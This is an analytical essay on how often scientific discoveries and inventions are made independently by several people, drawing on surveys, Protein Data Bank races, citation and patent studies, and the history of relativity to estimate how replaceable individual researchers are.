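In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists at American universities. In *Competition in Science* (1974) he reported that more than 60% of them had lost a discovery to another scientist who published it first. Clancy gives the figure as 63% and says this had happened to 16% more than once.

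The 63% covers whole careers, so it does not measure how often a rival scoops any one project. Hagstrom also asked scientists, "How concerned are you that you might be anticipated in your current research?" (quoted in Hong and Walsh's 2008 paper *For Money or Glory?*). In reply, 1.2% of respondents chose "I have already been anticipated". Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project and that the risk is the same throughout. If so, about as many again would be scooped before they finished, making the risk roughly 2.5% per project.

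This estimate depends on only about 23 people (1.2% of 1,947). Sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.4 to 3.4% per project. The estimate may also be too low, because scientists who had dropped a project after a rival published it would probably not have described it as their current research.

The career figure also suggests a higher risk. At 2.5% per project, a scientist would need about 40 projects to have a 63% chance of losing at least one race. Some of the older respondents may have done that many, but it seems like a lot for the average respondent. If respondents averaged 20 projects, the risk per project would have to be nearly 5%. Alternatively, scientists may have counted looser overlaps when looking back over their careers than when considering their current work.

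About a third of Hagstrom's respondents were concerned about losing the race on their current work, although only about one in 80 had already lost it. Hong and Walsh compared his results with those of a smaller survey from 1998. Among mathematicians, physicists and experimental biologists, the share who were at least slightly concerned had risen from 64% to 74%, and among the biologists alone from 63% to 81%. This is good evidence that scientists worried more, but worry could have increased without rivals beating them more often. Merton's argument from scientists' anxiety about priority has the same weakness.

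### Protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Two teams that study the same protein are trying to find the same shape, usually with the same method, so it is much easier to tell whether they made the same discovery than it is in cases like the electric lamp or the conservation of energy.

Journals require these scientists to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish it. The archive keeps the structure secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, or for a year if there is no paper. The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this delay to find rival teams. A team that deposited its structure before a rival's became public must have finished without seeing the rival's result, and would very probably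 have been first if the rival had not existed.

In 2013, for example, teams in Irvine, California, and Leiden in the Netherlands solved the structure of the same enzyme joined to its partner protein. The Irvine team deposited its structure on 27 March and the Leiden team on 3 April. Irvine's became public on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August. The Leiden scientists wrote that the two teams had found essentially the same arrangement. Without the Irvine team, other biologists would have waited about nine weeks longer. Across all races of this kind, the losing structure came out on average a little over four months after the winning one.

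Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 structures in their data, or just under 5%. Clancy, who used an earlier draft, gives the share of proteins with more than one discoverer as 2.9%, but in the published paper that figure is the share of projects that lost a race. The 5% is more useful for judging replaceability because it includes the winners, and a winner with a rival four months behind was highly replaceable.

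The count depends on what Hill and Stein accepted as the same protein. They required the two amino-acid sequences to be at least 50% similar, so some of the "same" structures belong to related proteins from different organisms. The mouse version might not have satisfied a biologist who needed the human one. They also excluded any later deposit that shared an author with the first, so one group's follow-up work does not count as a rival's (Hill and Stein 2024, online appendix).

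The 5% is too low in other respects. It leaves out races in which the teams finished within two weeks of each other and pairs that a journal published side by side, although these are the clearest multiples. The 67,297 structures also include many follow-up studies of proteins whose shape was already public, so those teams could not be scooped on it.

Most importantly, the 2.9% figure leaves out rivals who were further behind. Most teams report when they collected their X-ray data, typically one to two years before they deposited a structure. Hill and Stein used these dates to identify 1,778 teams that had their data but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival's became public. The same comparison included 979 teams that lost after depositing. If that ratio holds for the whole archive, about 8% of projects lost a race before or after depositing.

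It is less certain that the teams further behind would have finished on their own. They were more likely than the late losers to use a technique that starts from a known, similar structure, and the winner had just provided one. They also took 1.4 years longer to publish than the late losers, and their papers' titles were slightly less likely to mention structure and slightly more likely to mention function or mechanism. But the archive has no record of teams that gave up when they heard the news, so the 8% could also be too low.

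Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine having just completed a very promising project and to estimate the chance that someone would scoop it before publication. The average answer was 27%. In the archive, the rate for comparable high-profile projects was 8%. Part of the gap may exist because scientists were thinking of looser overlaps than a matching structure. The survey's response rate was also low, at 9% of those invited. Still, the gap is more evidence that scientists' fears are a poor measure of how many rivals they have.

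### Shared words and shared citations

Few fields have an archive like this, so other researchers have searched for rivals in the text and citations of published papers. Painter, van der Wouden, Laubichler and colleagues (2020) looked for technical words that first appeared between 2007 and 2011 in evolutionary medicine, which uses ideas about evolution to understand disease. According to Clancy, 3,488 of these words appeared again in at least one later year, and two or more papers had introduced 197 of those (5.6%) in the same year.

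Clancy thinks that 2 to 3% is more plausible, because one author may have used the same new word in several papers. Painter and colleagues checked 22 papers that had introduced lasting words at the same time as others. Their citations and co-authors suggest that 19 were independent. This supports the idea that separate teams introduce the same concept at the same time, but it does not show how many of the 197 words were introduced by separate teams.

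A shared word is also only loose evidence of a shared discovery. Two papers might apply the same genetics term to different diseases, in which case neither could have replaced the other. Two papers that made the same point in different words would count as singletons, as would two that used the same word in December and the following January.

Citations can give a closer match. If later authors repeatedly cite two papers together, inside one pair of brackets, they probably think both papers showed the same thing. In *Idea Twins*, Bikard (2020) used this pattern to find 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The papers in each pair had similar wording and were published close together, often back to back in the same issue of a journal.

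Dividing the 10,927 pairs by the 29.3 million papers in PubMed gives a rate of about 0.04%, but most of those papers could never have qualified. Bikard's method requires both twins to have at least five citations, and it requires the full text of at least three papers that cite them together. Clancy did not know how many papers meet these conditions. If one paper in ten does, the rate is about 0.4%, and if one in a hundred does, it is 3.7%. Clancy argues that the true rate is well below 3% as long as at least one paper in a hundred qualifies, but the qualifying share would have to be a little higher than one in a hundred.

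Hill and Stein point out that Bikard's method also misses races in which one team received nearly all the citations or the losing team abandoned its project. The losing team in such a race might still have delivered the result if the winner had not.

Kim and colleagues also used their whole-network method to look for twins that simple citation counts would overlook. The method gives each paper two positions, one based on the work it drew on and the other on the work that later drew on it. Two papers that announce the same discovery should be close together in the second position, because later scientists use them in the same way. Among about 330,000 physics papers, the team found 18,417 pairs in which each paper was the other's closest neighbour and both were published in the same year.

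They then read the 80 papers among these with more than 300 citations. In 34 cases, the authors acknowledged that somebody else had independently made the same discovery. Another 30 belonged to sets in which the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, and the remaining 16 were neither. Even among highly cited papers, then, fewer than half of the program's candidates were real multiples. If the same proportion held for all the candidates, nearly 5% of the physics papers would report a discovery that somebody else made independently. There is little reason to think it does, because every paper has a closest neighbour, and two obscure papers may be neighbours only because they are on the same topic. Kim and colleagues have a good way to find cases to read, but estimating a base rate would require checking a random sample of the less-cited pairs.

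### Patents

Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the Patent Office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Clancy takes his count from Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, who collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. He compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from 1996 to 2012, a period two years earlier because a decision usually took a few years. This gives a rate of 0.02%, or one interference for every 4,700 patents.

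The 0.02% figure measures how rarely two inventors ended up in an interference, and it is a very poor guide to how replaceable they were. If it were the annual probability of rediscovery, someone else would take 5,000 years on average to make the same invention, which nobody believes. Inventors have good reason to search for earlier patents before they pay for an application, and those who find one usually stop. Other rivals never apply. An interference also required two applications to overlap so closely, and to be filed so close together in time, that the patent office could not simply reject the later one.

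Rejected applications give a much higher rate. If an examiner finds that an earlier patent covers an invention, they reject the new application for lack of novelty and cite the earlier patent. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007 and found that examiners had cited about 14% of them as grounds for rejecting an application filed between 2008 and 2017.

Clancy's main task in making the estimate is deciding how many of these rejections were real reinventions. A patent application lists claims, and perhaps only one of them overlaps with an earlier patent. Applicants often begin with deliberately broad claims and narrow them when the examiner objects. Suppose a company claims every folding bicycle with a locking hinge, learns that somebody has already patented one, and then obtains a patent on its own unusual hinge. The examiner rejected the original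 claim for lack of novelty, but the company had not reinvented the earlier bicycle.

To remove such cases, Clancy used a study by Frakes and Wasserman of another 1.4 million applications. Examiners rejected 56% of these for lack of novelty at some point, and 32% never became patents. Applications also fail for other reasons, such as obviousness, but Clancy assumes for the sake of argument that every failure was due to lack of novelty. Then at most 32 out of 56, or 57%, of novelty rejections were serious enough to end the application. Multiplying 14% by 57% gives 8%, so he concludes that at most about 8% of patented inventions were reinvented in a decade, or roughly 0.8% a year.

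Clancy puts little weight on this number because it could be wrong in either direction. It may be too low because it leaves out everyone who could have made the invention but found the patent first and worked on something else. It may also be too high because some rejected applicants had read the earlier patent and were trying to patent a slightly altered copy.

It could be too low for two further reasons. First, Frakes and Wasserman's data are about applications, whereas the 14% is a share of earlier patents. If examiners cited one patent against five applications, the chance that at least one of the five failed is higher than 57%. Second, for a patent issued in 1999, the count excludes any rival who applied before 2008, when someone working on the same problem would have been most likely to finish.

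A change in the law helps to show how much of the overlap arose because inventors did not know of earlier applications. In 2000 the Patent Office began to publish most applications 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them secret until it granted a patent. Lück and colleagues compared applications from just before and just after the change. Earlier publication reduced the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones by only 5 to 15%. Most of the overlap must therefore have come either from inventors who did not find the published application and so reinvented what it described, or from inventors who knew of it and applied anyway.

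### From scooping rates to missing results

To estimate how long a dropped idea stays missing, Clancy treats the 2 to 3% in the academic studies as the chance that someone else publishes it in any given year. After 20 years, 67% of dropped ideas would still be missing at a 2% annual chance (0.98²⁰), and 54% at 3% (0.97²⁰).

The conversion depends heavily on the period the original percentage covers. The table applies the same formula to several of the figures above.

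| Starting figure | Period it covers | Annual rediscovery probability (h) | Still missing after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by Hagstrom, 2.5% per project | 1 year | 2.5% | 60% |
| The same survey | 2 years | 1.3% | 78% |
| Hill and Stein, losses after deposit, 2.9% | 4 months | 8.5% | 17% |
| Hill and Stein, losses before and after deposit, about 8% | 2 years | 4.1% | 43% |
| Patents that others reinvented, at most 8% by Clancy's estimate | 10 years | 0.8% | 85% |

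Allowing for longer projects lowers h, but the protein data need an upward correction. The 2.9% covers only the months between deposit and publication, so treating it as an annual risk makes structural biologists look less replaceable than they are. If the risk were the same throughout a two-year project, rivals would scoop about 16% of projects rather than the 8% in the archive. Either the risk is higher near the end, perhaps because a new technique lets several teams finish at about the same time, or many early losers gave up and left no record. An h of 4 to 9% seems reasonable for protein structures, well above Clancy's 2 to 3%. This range may not apply to fields where questions are more open and two teams rarely look for exactly the same answer.

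The assumption that h stays constant is hard to check, because the scooping data only cover periods when at least one team was working on the problem. That team had decided that the problem was worth solving and could now be solved, and other people were likely to think the same. Ten years later, they might all have moved on, which would lower h. But h could also rise, because one technique for solving a structure starts from a known, similar one. Each time other teams solve a close relative of an unsolved protein, the missing structure becomes easier to work out.

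Clancy's calculation also treats all ideas as equally likely to have a rival. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, argue that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors. The protein races fit this, since papers on raced structures averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom likewise found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race. So if 60% of dropped results were still missing after 20 years, science would probably have lost less than 60% of the dropped results' total value.

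Finally, a scooping rate counts only the rivals who went ahead. Others may avoid a problem because they know a scientist is already working on it, and some of them would have taken it up otherwise. If one rival stays away for every one who competes, then without the original author h would be 5% rather than 2.5%, and the share of results still missing after 20 years would be 36% rather than 60%.

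Nobody has measured how many rivals stay away from a problem because someone else is working on it, but there were probably more of them in 1966 than there are now. Hong and Walsh report that the share of scientists in their three fields who felt safe discussing their current work with everyone doing similar research fell from about half in 1966 to 28% in 1998. Researchers who talk freely know which problems other people have taken. Hill and Stein mention that early crystallographers, a small community, had an honour system that discouraged them from encroaching on one another's projects, but it broke down as the field grew and became more competitive. Hagstrom's 2.5% may therefore understate how soon others would have taken up an abandoned problem, while the protein data, which come from a more secretive time, should be less affected.

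### Why famous inventions have higher rates

Potter's count of major inventions found parallel efforts for 55% and more than one success or near-success for 38%, many times the rates in these studies. The time window alone could explain much of the difference. The protein data cover rivals who finished within months of each other, and Painter and colleagues required two papers in the same year, whereas Potter set no time limit. If h is 2.5%, the chance that someone else reaches a result within 20 years is 40%, slightly above Potter's 38%, so a low scooping rate is compatible with a high rate of multiple invention.

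His definition of a rival was also broader, since it included failed attempts and some mere descriptions. A team that spent three years trying to crystallise a protein and failed would not appear in the Protein Data Bank. If the archive listed such teams, it would show rivals for many more of its structures, but it would still be unclear how many of those teams could have replaced the successful one.

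The samples also differ, because Potter chose major inventions, whereas the Protein Data Bank and the patent records include thousands of results that hardly anyone was waiting for. Even among protein structures, the share that lost a race was nearly three times as high in the sample of early-stage races for the leading journals as in the whole archive. An ordinary result may therefore be much harder to replace than the telephone was, but the gap between 38% and 2.9% greatly exaggerates the difference.

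## Field size and the chance that someone else finds a result

The more teams are looking for a result, the sooner one of them is likely to find it. Suppose n teams are working on the same problem, each has a chance p of solving it in a given year, and one team's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

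If one of the teams is missing, the chance that at least one of the others finds the result in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1). This is the annual rediscovery probability, h, for a result that the missing team would have delivered. The table gives both figures for p = 2%.

| Teams on the problem | Chance that someone succeeds in a year | The same chance without one team (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
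| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 50 | 64% | 63% |
| 100 | 87% | 86% |

If one of five teams makes a discovery, the other four would have needed about 13 more years on average to make it. But a scientist deciding whether to start the fifth team can expect to make much less difference, because four times out of five another team will make the discovery first. Averaged over both outcomes, the fifth team brings the result forward by about two and a half years. With 50 teams, losing the team that makes the discovery would delay the result by less than two years, and adding the 50th team brings it forward by less than two weeks.

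### When the teams share a method

Adding teams helps less when they are all likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose 50 teams use the same method, and there is a 50% chance that it cannot solve the problem at all. If it can, each team has a 4% chance a year, so a single team's chance in the first year is still 2%. If the method works, at least one of the 50 teams will almost certainly succeed within ten years, but the overall chance of success is only 50%. Five teams with five different methods, each with the same 50% chance of working, would have a 60% chance of at least one success over the same period.

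For results that people do find, shared methods instead raise the chance that someone else would have found them. Once one of the 50 teams has succeeded, we know that the method they all share works. The chance that at least one of the other 49 finds the result in the next year is then 86%, compared with 63% if the teams had been independent. A field whose members all think alike may therefore produce many multiples and still miss a large share of what it could have found. Those multiples are good evidence that its members could replace one another, but no evidence that they could replace an outsider with a different method.

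### The number of people on the problem

The n in the formula is the number of teams working on one problem, which can be small even in a very large field. Machine-learning researchers were publishing more than 4,000 papers a month in 2023, and Karl, Kemeter and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that even people in specialised subfields are bound to work on the same problems. Whether they do depends on how many problems there are and how evenly researchers are spread across them.

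Consider a hypothetical field with 5,000 teams and 2,500 open problems. If 2,000 of the teams work on the 20 most famous problems, each of those problems has 100 teams, while the others have an average of 1.2. If the field then doubles in size and all the newcomers choose famous problems, each famous problem will have 350 teams, but results on the other 2,480 will be as hard to replace as before.

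### Which proteins attract rivals

Testing whether important problems attract more teams requires a measure of importance that does not depend on what happened later. Citations are a poor measure because a paper may receive many for being well executed or having a famous author. In their second study of the Protein Data Bank, Hill and Stein instead estimated how promising each protein would have looked before anyone solved its structure. They started with more than 4,000 variables, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from, the gene that codes for it and the number of papers already written about it. A statistical program then selected the variables that best predicted how highly a structure's paper would rank by citations in its first three years.

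They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this predicted importance with those at the 10th. The promising proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, an increase of more than 60% on a base of about 6%. In Hill and Stein's 2020 draft, which used a different measure of competition, the promising proteins had about 30% more deposits.

These differences are modest. The annual risks that Clancy assumes for important and ordinary papers differ by a factor of three to five. The protein study probably understates the gap, because its predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citation rank and the biologists had much more information about their proteins than the program used. The gap is also much larger at the extremes. Clancy notes that the busiest group of near-identical proteins had almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group,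 though some of those teams may have started after the first structure was public.

The higher citation counts of structures with rivals support the same conclusion, as does the link between citations and lost races that Hagstrom reported in *Competition in Science*. According to Clancy, that link held even after allowing for how many papers each scientist had published, so it did not arise merely because productive scientists enter more races. Clancy also reports that Cotropia and Schwartz found that more valuable patents, as judged by citations, lawsuits and whether the owner kept paying the renewal fees, were more likely to block a later application. This evidence is weaker, because examiners may know the valuable patents better and more people may try to imitate them.

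It is less clear how far the pattern extends beyond structural biology. Hill and Stein asked scientists in several fields, from ecology to social psychology, to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that it would probably appear in a leading journal and others that it would appear in a middling one. In every field, the first group thought a rival was more likely, but the difference was unusually large in structural biology. Hill and Stein point out that important projects attract more competition only if researchers agree in advance on which projects are important. Structural biologists have something close to a list of unsolved proteins. Without such a list, someone trying to open up a new line of research may have no rivals, even if the work turns out to be very important.

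### What competition does to speed and quality

Biologists completed the promising structures about two and a half months faster, measured from collecting the X-ray data to depositing them. These structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations worse on an index of precision and fit to the data.

Quality might be lower for promising proteins because they are harder to solve. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with covering as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they had less reason to worry about coming second. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have fallen with importance just as steeply for these groups as for the scientists competing to publish. It fell for both, but more steeply for the competing scientists, and the difference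 accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate of the effect of competition, because the genomics groups may have raced to some extent too.

Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to grow new crystals and repeat the experiment. Hill and Stein put the cost of these improvements at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. An extra team in a race may therefore help produce a structure a few months sooner but make the first version worse.

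Fear of rivals also affects how quickly the remaining teams would deliver a result if one dropped out. Structural biologists who imagined a rival was very likely said they would finish a project in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who imagined they were almost certainly alone. If one team in a two-team race withdraws in secret, the other will presumably carry on at the same pace, but if the first announces its withdrawal, the other could slow down and deliver the result several months later.

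### Why researchers crowd onto the same problems

Most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first, and this can draw more people to a problem than it needs. Suppose 49 teams are working on a problem, each with a 2% chance of solving it each year, and the answer is needed within three years. A 50th team would raise the chance of an answer in time by only 0.3 percentage points. But its own chance of getting the credit would be about 1.9%, the same as any other team's, and most of that would come at the expense of the other 49.

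If the 50th team instead worked alone on an equally hard problem, it would have a 5.9% chance of success within three years. A team that cares only about credit, and expects credit in proportion to a problem's importance, would choose to work on the crowded problem if it were just over three times as important as the other one. Joining would be better for science only if the crowded problem were about 20 times as important.

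In 1987 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argued that competition also leads researchers to choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two teams use the same method, which has a 20% chance of working, and they are equally likely to finish first if it does. Each has a 10% chance of getting the credit. If one team switched to an unrelated method with a 10% chance of working, the chance that somebody solves the problem would rise from 20% to 28%, but the switching team's chance of credit would fall to 9%, so it has a reason not to switch.

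The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that the desire for credit can also spread scientists out. If three teams were using the familiar method, each would have only about a 7% chance, and one of them would do better to switch. Scientists who cared only about the truth might all stay with the method most likely to work. Another philosopher, Michael Strevens, later defended rewarding only the first discoverer, arguing that society also gains little from a second discovery. Whether competition for credit produces too much crowding therefore depends on how many people already work in an area and how good the alternatives are.

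The loser gets a fair amount of credit. Hill and Stein estimate that in protein races the losing paper receives 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Scientists seem to expect worse. Those surveyed thought the losing paper would get 59% fewer citations than the winner, when it actually got 21% fewer. Some journals now promise to consider papers that a rival has recently scooped. According to Hill and Stein's model, sharing credit more equally would give scientists less reason to rush, but might also lead them to invest less in starting projects.

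### Duplication as insurance and as a check

Some duplication is useful because a second team can still get the result if the first team's crystals fail to grow, a key student leaves, or the laboratory runs out of money. Duplication gives much less protection against a flaw in a method that both teams use.

A second team can also show whether the first was right. In the race between Irvine and Leiden, the Leiden team used magnetic resonance as well as X-rays. Its matching result was a better check than a repeat of the Irvine experiment would have been, because two different techniques are less likely to produce the same error.

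Duplication is hardest to defend when nobody learns from it. Karl and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers rarely publish methods that fail to beat existing ones, so others waste time and computing power on ideas that have already failed. Ten teams may try the same bad idea one after another, and anyone who counted them as ten independent chances of success would greatly overestimate how likely the field was to solve the problem.

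### Whether larger fields discover more

Even if researchers in a larger field find more results, they may not build on them. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. When a subject produced about 1,000 papers a year, 49% of them scored above zero on the disruption index, meaning that later authors tended to cite the paper without the work it had built on. The share was 27% at 10,000 papers a year and 13% at 100,000.

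The most-cited papers were also harder to displace in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too much to read may rely on work they already know and judge new papers by how they relate to it. New ideas may also arrive so fast that they compete for attention and none has time to spread through the field.

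On this evidence, more people make more discoveries, but far fewer per person. The share of disruptive papers fell from 49% in a field of 1,000 papers to 13% in a field of 100,000, but their number rose from 490 to 13,000. With a stricter definition of disruption, the share fell from 8.8% to 0.6% and the number rose from 88 to 600. A field 100 times as large therefore produced about seven times as many highly disruptive papers.

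Even the fall per person may not be caused by field size. Chu and Evans acknowledge that fields could settle on a stable set of central works as they mature, and happen to grow at the same time, although they found that size had an effect beyond that of time. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982, yet Chu and Evans accept that the field has progressed since then.

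Researchers in a large field may be better at finding a missing result than at noticing it once it is published. In 1980, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% of its field typically took nine years to do so if the field published 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year if it published 100,000. Hardly any papers in the large fields reached that level slowly. A result that attracted little attention at first might therefore stay overlooked until someone found it again, even if many people could have found it the first time.

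## Kinds of contribution that are duplicated often or rarely

Many researchers will work on the same problem only if they know it exists and think it is worth solving. We should therefore expect answers to well-known questions to have several discoverers, and new questions, chance observations and unfashionable theories to have few. Clancy worries about ideas whose importance nobody can foresee for the same reason.

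Clancy concludes that the main ideas in science and technology are fairly secure against the loss of individual researchers, but the smaller ideas that branch off them are not. How secure the main ideas are depends on how many of them looked important at the start. Suppose the chance that someone else finds a dropped idea in a given year (h) is 10% if the idea looks important and 2.5% otherwise. After 20 years, 12% of the dropped ideas that looked important would still be missing, compared with 60% of the others. If half of the main ideas had looked minor at the start, 36% of them would still be missing 20 years after being dropped.

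There is hardly any direct evidence on ideas that looked minor but turned out to be important. Even Hill and Stein, who estimated how promising each protein looked in advance, did not separately examine those that looked unpromising but later proved important.

Potter's reply to Clancy relied on inventions whose value became clear only later, such as electrical induction. But people can look for an effect before it has an obvious use. After Hans Christian Ørsted showed in 1820 that an electric current deflects a compass needle, several physicists tried to get a current from a magnet. The question was well known, even if none of them foresaw power stations.

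*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports similar rates for electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic, medical and other inventions, which is also weak evidence against Clancy. With 190 inventions in six categories, a typical category has about 30, so a true rate of 55% could easily come out as 40% or 70%. The categories also group inventions by the technical problem the inventor had to solve, not by whether anyone else was trying to solve it. Mauve dye, which William Perkin made by accident while trying to synthesise quinine, is in the same category as the Haber-Bosch process, which several chemists had been pursuing.

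### Accidents

Lemley thinks that nearly all significant inventions are multiples, and that the few true singletons often come from an accident or an experimental error. That is plausible, but he supports it with a popular book by Steven Johnson rather than a count. Stainless steel doesn't fit the claim well, because it had seven discoverers and Potter suggests that people would have noticed its value even if they had only stumbled across it.

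An accidental discovery is more replaceable when the accident happens often and witnesses are likely to follow it up. If the accident happens in ten laboratories a year and each has a 1% chance of pursuing it, h is nearly 10%, as high as Clancy's figure for an important idea. If it can happen in only one laboratory, h is 1%.

Green fluorescent protein is closer to the second case. Osamu Shimomura found it in the 1960s while working out how a jellyfish glows, a question few others were studying. Biologists later attached it to other proteins to track them inside cells, and several laboratories had that idea at about the same time. Once the protein was known, the idea of using it this way was easy to replace, but Shimomura's discovery may not have been.

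### Inventions that could have come earlier

Another way to find contributions with few potential discoverers is to look for inventions that were possible long before anyone made them. Potter has since used Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate how much earlier people could have made a wide range of inventions. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine powerful for its weight. Such engines existed from about 1880, so an aeroplane was feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning came quite late.

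A long gap between when an invention becomes feasible and when someone makes it suggests that the yearly chance of discovery was low. If the yearly chance were 10%, the probability of 50 years passing without success would be only 0.5%, compared with 36% if the yearly chance were 2%.

The gap is easy to overestimate, though. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, warns that anyone who argues that an invention could have come much earlier must examine every part, material and manufacturing process, because one missing, unreliable or overly expensive component may explain the whole delay. On the other hand, Potter's new list has the same survivorship problem as his first, which makes the typical gap look shorter than it is.

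An inventor can be easy to replace even when the invention came long after it first became possible. Crawford Long in Georgia and William Morton in Boston both used ether as an anaesthetic for surgery in the 1840s, within about four years of each other, so losing Morton might have delayed anaesthesia very little. But if a surgeon had introduced it in 1810, losing that surgeon could have delayed it by decades.

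### Shared information and contact

Inventors may reach the same idea because they have the same training, know of the same problems, or have talked to each other. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, tried to separate these causes. They studied 3GPP, the consortium that writes the technical standards for mobile phone networks, because it keeps unusually full records. One of its working groups, on radio technology, held 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010, attended by 939 people from 53 firms. Firms race to patent whatever a standard will require and must declare those patents, so there is a record of nearly every invention.

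Kang and Bekkers compared 14,510 US patent applications in pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the firms had filed both applications after the same meeting, and so had the same documents about the problems to be solved. They also checked whether inventors of both had attended the meeting in person.

They then measured how similar the inventions were by using a language model to compare the wording of the patents' claims for nearly 64 million pairs. The average score was 0.61 out of a maximum of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.086. After allowing for the dates and for features such as citations, shared information raised the score by a negligible 0.001, and contact raised it by 0.018, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. These are increases in how similar two texts are, although the draft describes them as increases in the likelihood of parallel invention.

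The other measure was whether a patent examiner had cited one application as grounds for rejecting the other as not new or too obvious. This happened in about one in 10,000 of 12.9 million pairs. Shared information raised the chance by about one in 10,000, and contact by one or two in 10,000. In the published version, Kang, Bekkers and Ohyama (2024) also report that contact had the stronger and more robust effect.

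If each pair of applications has a one in 10,000 chance of being twins, an application compared with 5,000 others would have half a twin on average. If the twins were spread at random, about 39% of applications would have at least one. Some of these twins would be obvious variations rather than the same invention.

The study provides little evidence about training, because Kang and Bekkers assumed the engineers all had similar backgrounds. The effect of contact is also uncertain. Firms presumably send engineers to the meetings that cover their own work, so two engineers at the same meeting might have filed similar patents even if they had never spoken. If talking did lead them to the same idea, the duplicate would be poor evidence that either engineer was replaceable, since without one of them the conversation would not have happened.

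### Special and general relativity

The fact that nobody else published a famous result is not enough to show that it would have been missing for a long time without its discoverer. The best evidence would be letters and drafts that show how close other people were, and proof that they had everything they needed but did not use it. Experts' reactions are also useful evidence. If experts rejected the idea or failed to grasp it even after reading it, as happened with Mendel's laws of heredity, they were probably not about to find it themselves.

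By these tests, the equations of special relativity were easy to replace. Einstein wrote in a February 1955 letter that the theory "was ripe for discovery in 1905". *Convergences and Divergences* (Weinstein, 2025) describes how close others had come. Between 1902 and 1905, the journal *Annalen der Physik* published eight papers on the electrodynamics of moving bodies. Hendrik Lorentz had worked out a version of the equations that convert one observer's measurements of space and time into those of a second observer moving relative to the first. Henri Poincaré corrected them in a note dated 5 June 1905, and Einstein submitted his own paper on 30 June.

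There is no record that Einstein saw the note, and he had been discussing his main ideas with friends since at least the middle of May. But he had almost certainly read an earlier book by Poincaré, so their work was not entirely independent. Other historical accounts also make the theory look less like one person's work. *The Genesis of the Theory of Relativity* (Darrigol, 2005) calls it a myth that Einstein found the theory in a single stroke of genius. *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (Giacomini, 2025) describes the theory as the necessary expression of Maxwell's earlier theory of electricity and magnetism.

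But Weinstein's main point is that Poincaré and Einstein understood similar equations very differently. Both described how to synchronise distant clocks by exchanging signals. Poincaré thought the resulting time was a convenient fiction, and that the true time was the one shown by clocks at rest in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Einstein dropped the ether, defined time by synchronised clocks, and derived the equations from two general principles.

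This interpretation was harder to replace than the equations. *Progression of the Inevitable* quotes Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who says Lorentz and Poincaré never made the same leap even after they had read Einstein's paper. Isaacson thought someone else would have made it, but not for at least ten years. The reaction of the two leading rivals is good evidence that neither was about to make that leap, but weaker evidence about younger physicists, who were less committed to the ether.

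General relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915, is a better candidate for a result that would have come much later without him. The Conversation (2015) suggested that the world might have waited many decades for it, but not beyond 1979, when astronomers discovered the "twin quasar", a distant object that appears as two because gravity bends its light. The article says that this could only have made sense if spacetime was curved. That claim is too strong, because light can also bend in Newton's theory, though only half as much, and astronomers might have spent years trying to repair the old theory.

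If Einstein had died in 1906, general relativity could easily have taken decades. He began work on it in 1907, with the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and by 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann had turned that idea into a theory of curved spacetime. The main argument that someone else would have found the theory soon is that the mathematician David Hilbert reached its equations at nearly the same time as Einstein, in late 1915. But Hilbert was trying to complete Einstein's project. His work suggests that if Einstein had died in 1914, Hilbert or someone else would probably have finished the theory within a few years.

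General relativity also shows that a well-known question does not guarantee that many people will find the answer. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Many people wanted an explanation, but most looked for unseen matter near the Sun, and very few thought they needed a new theory of gravity.

### Natural selection without Darwin

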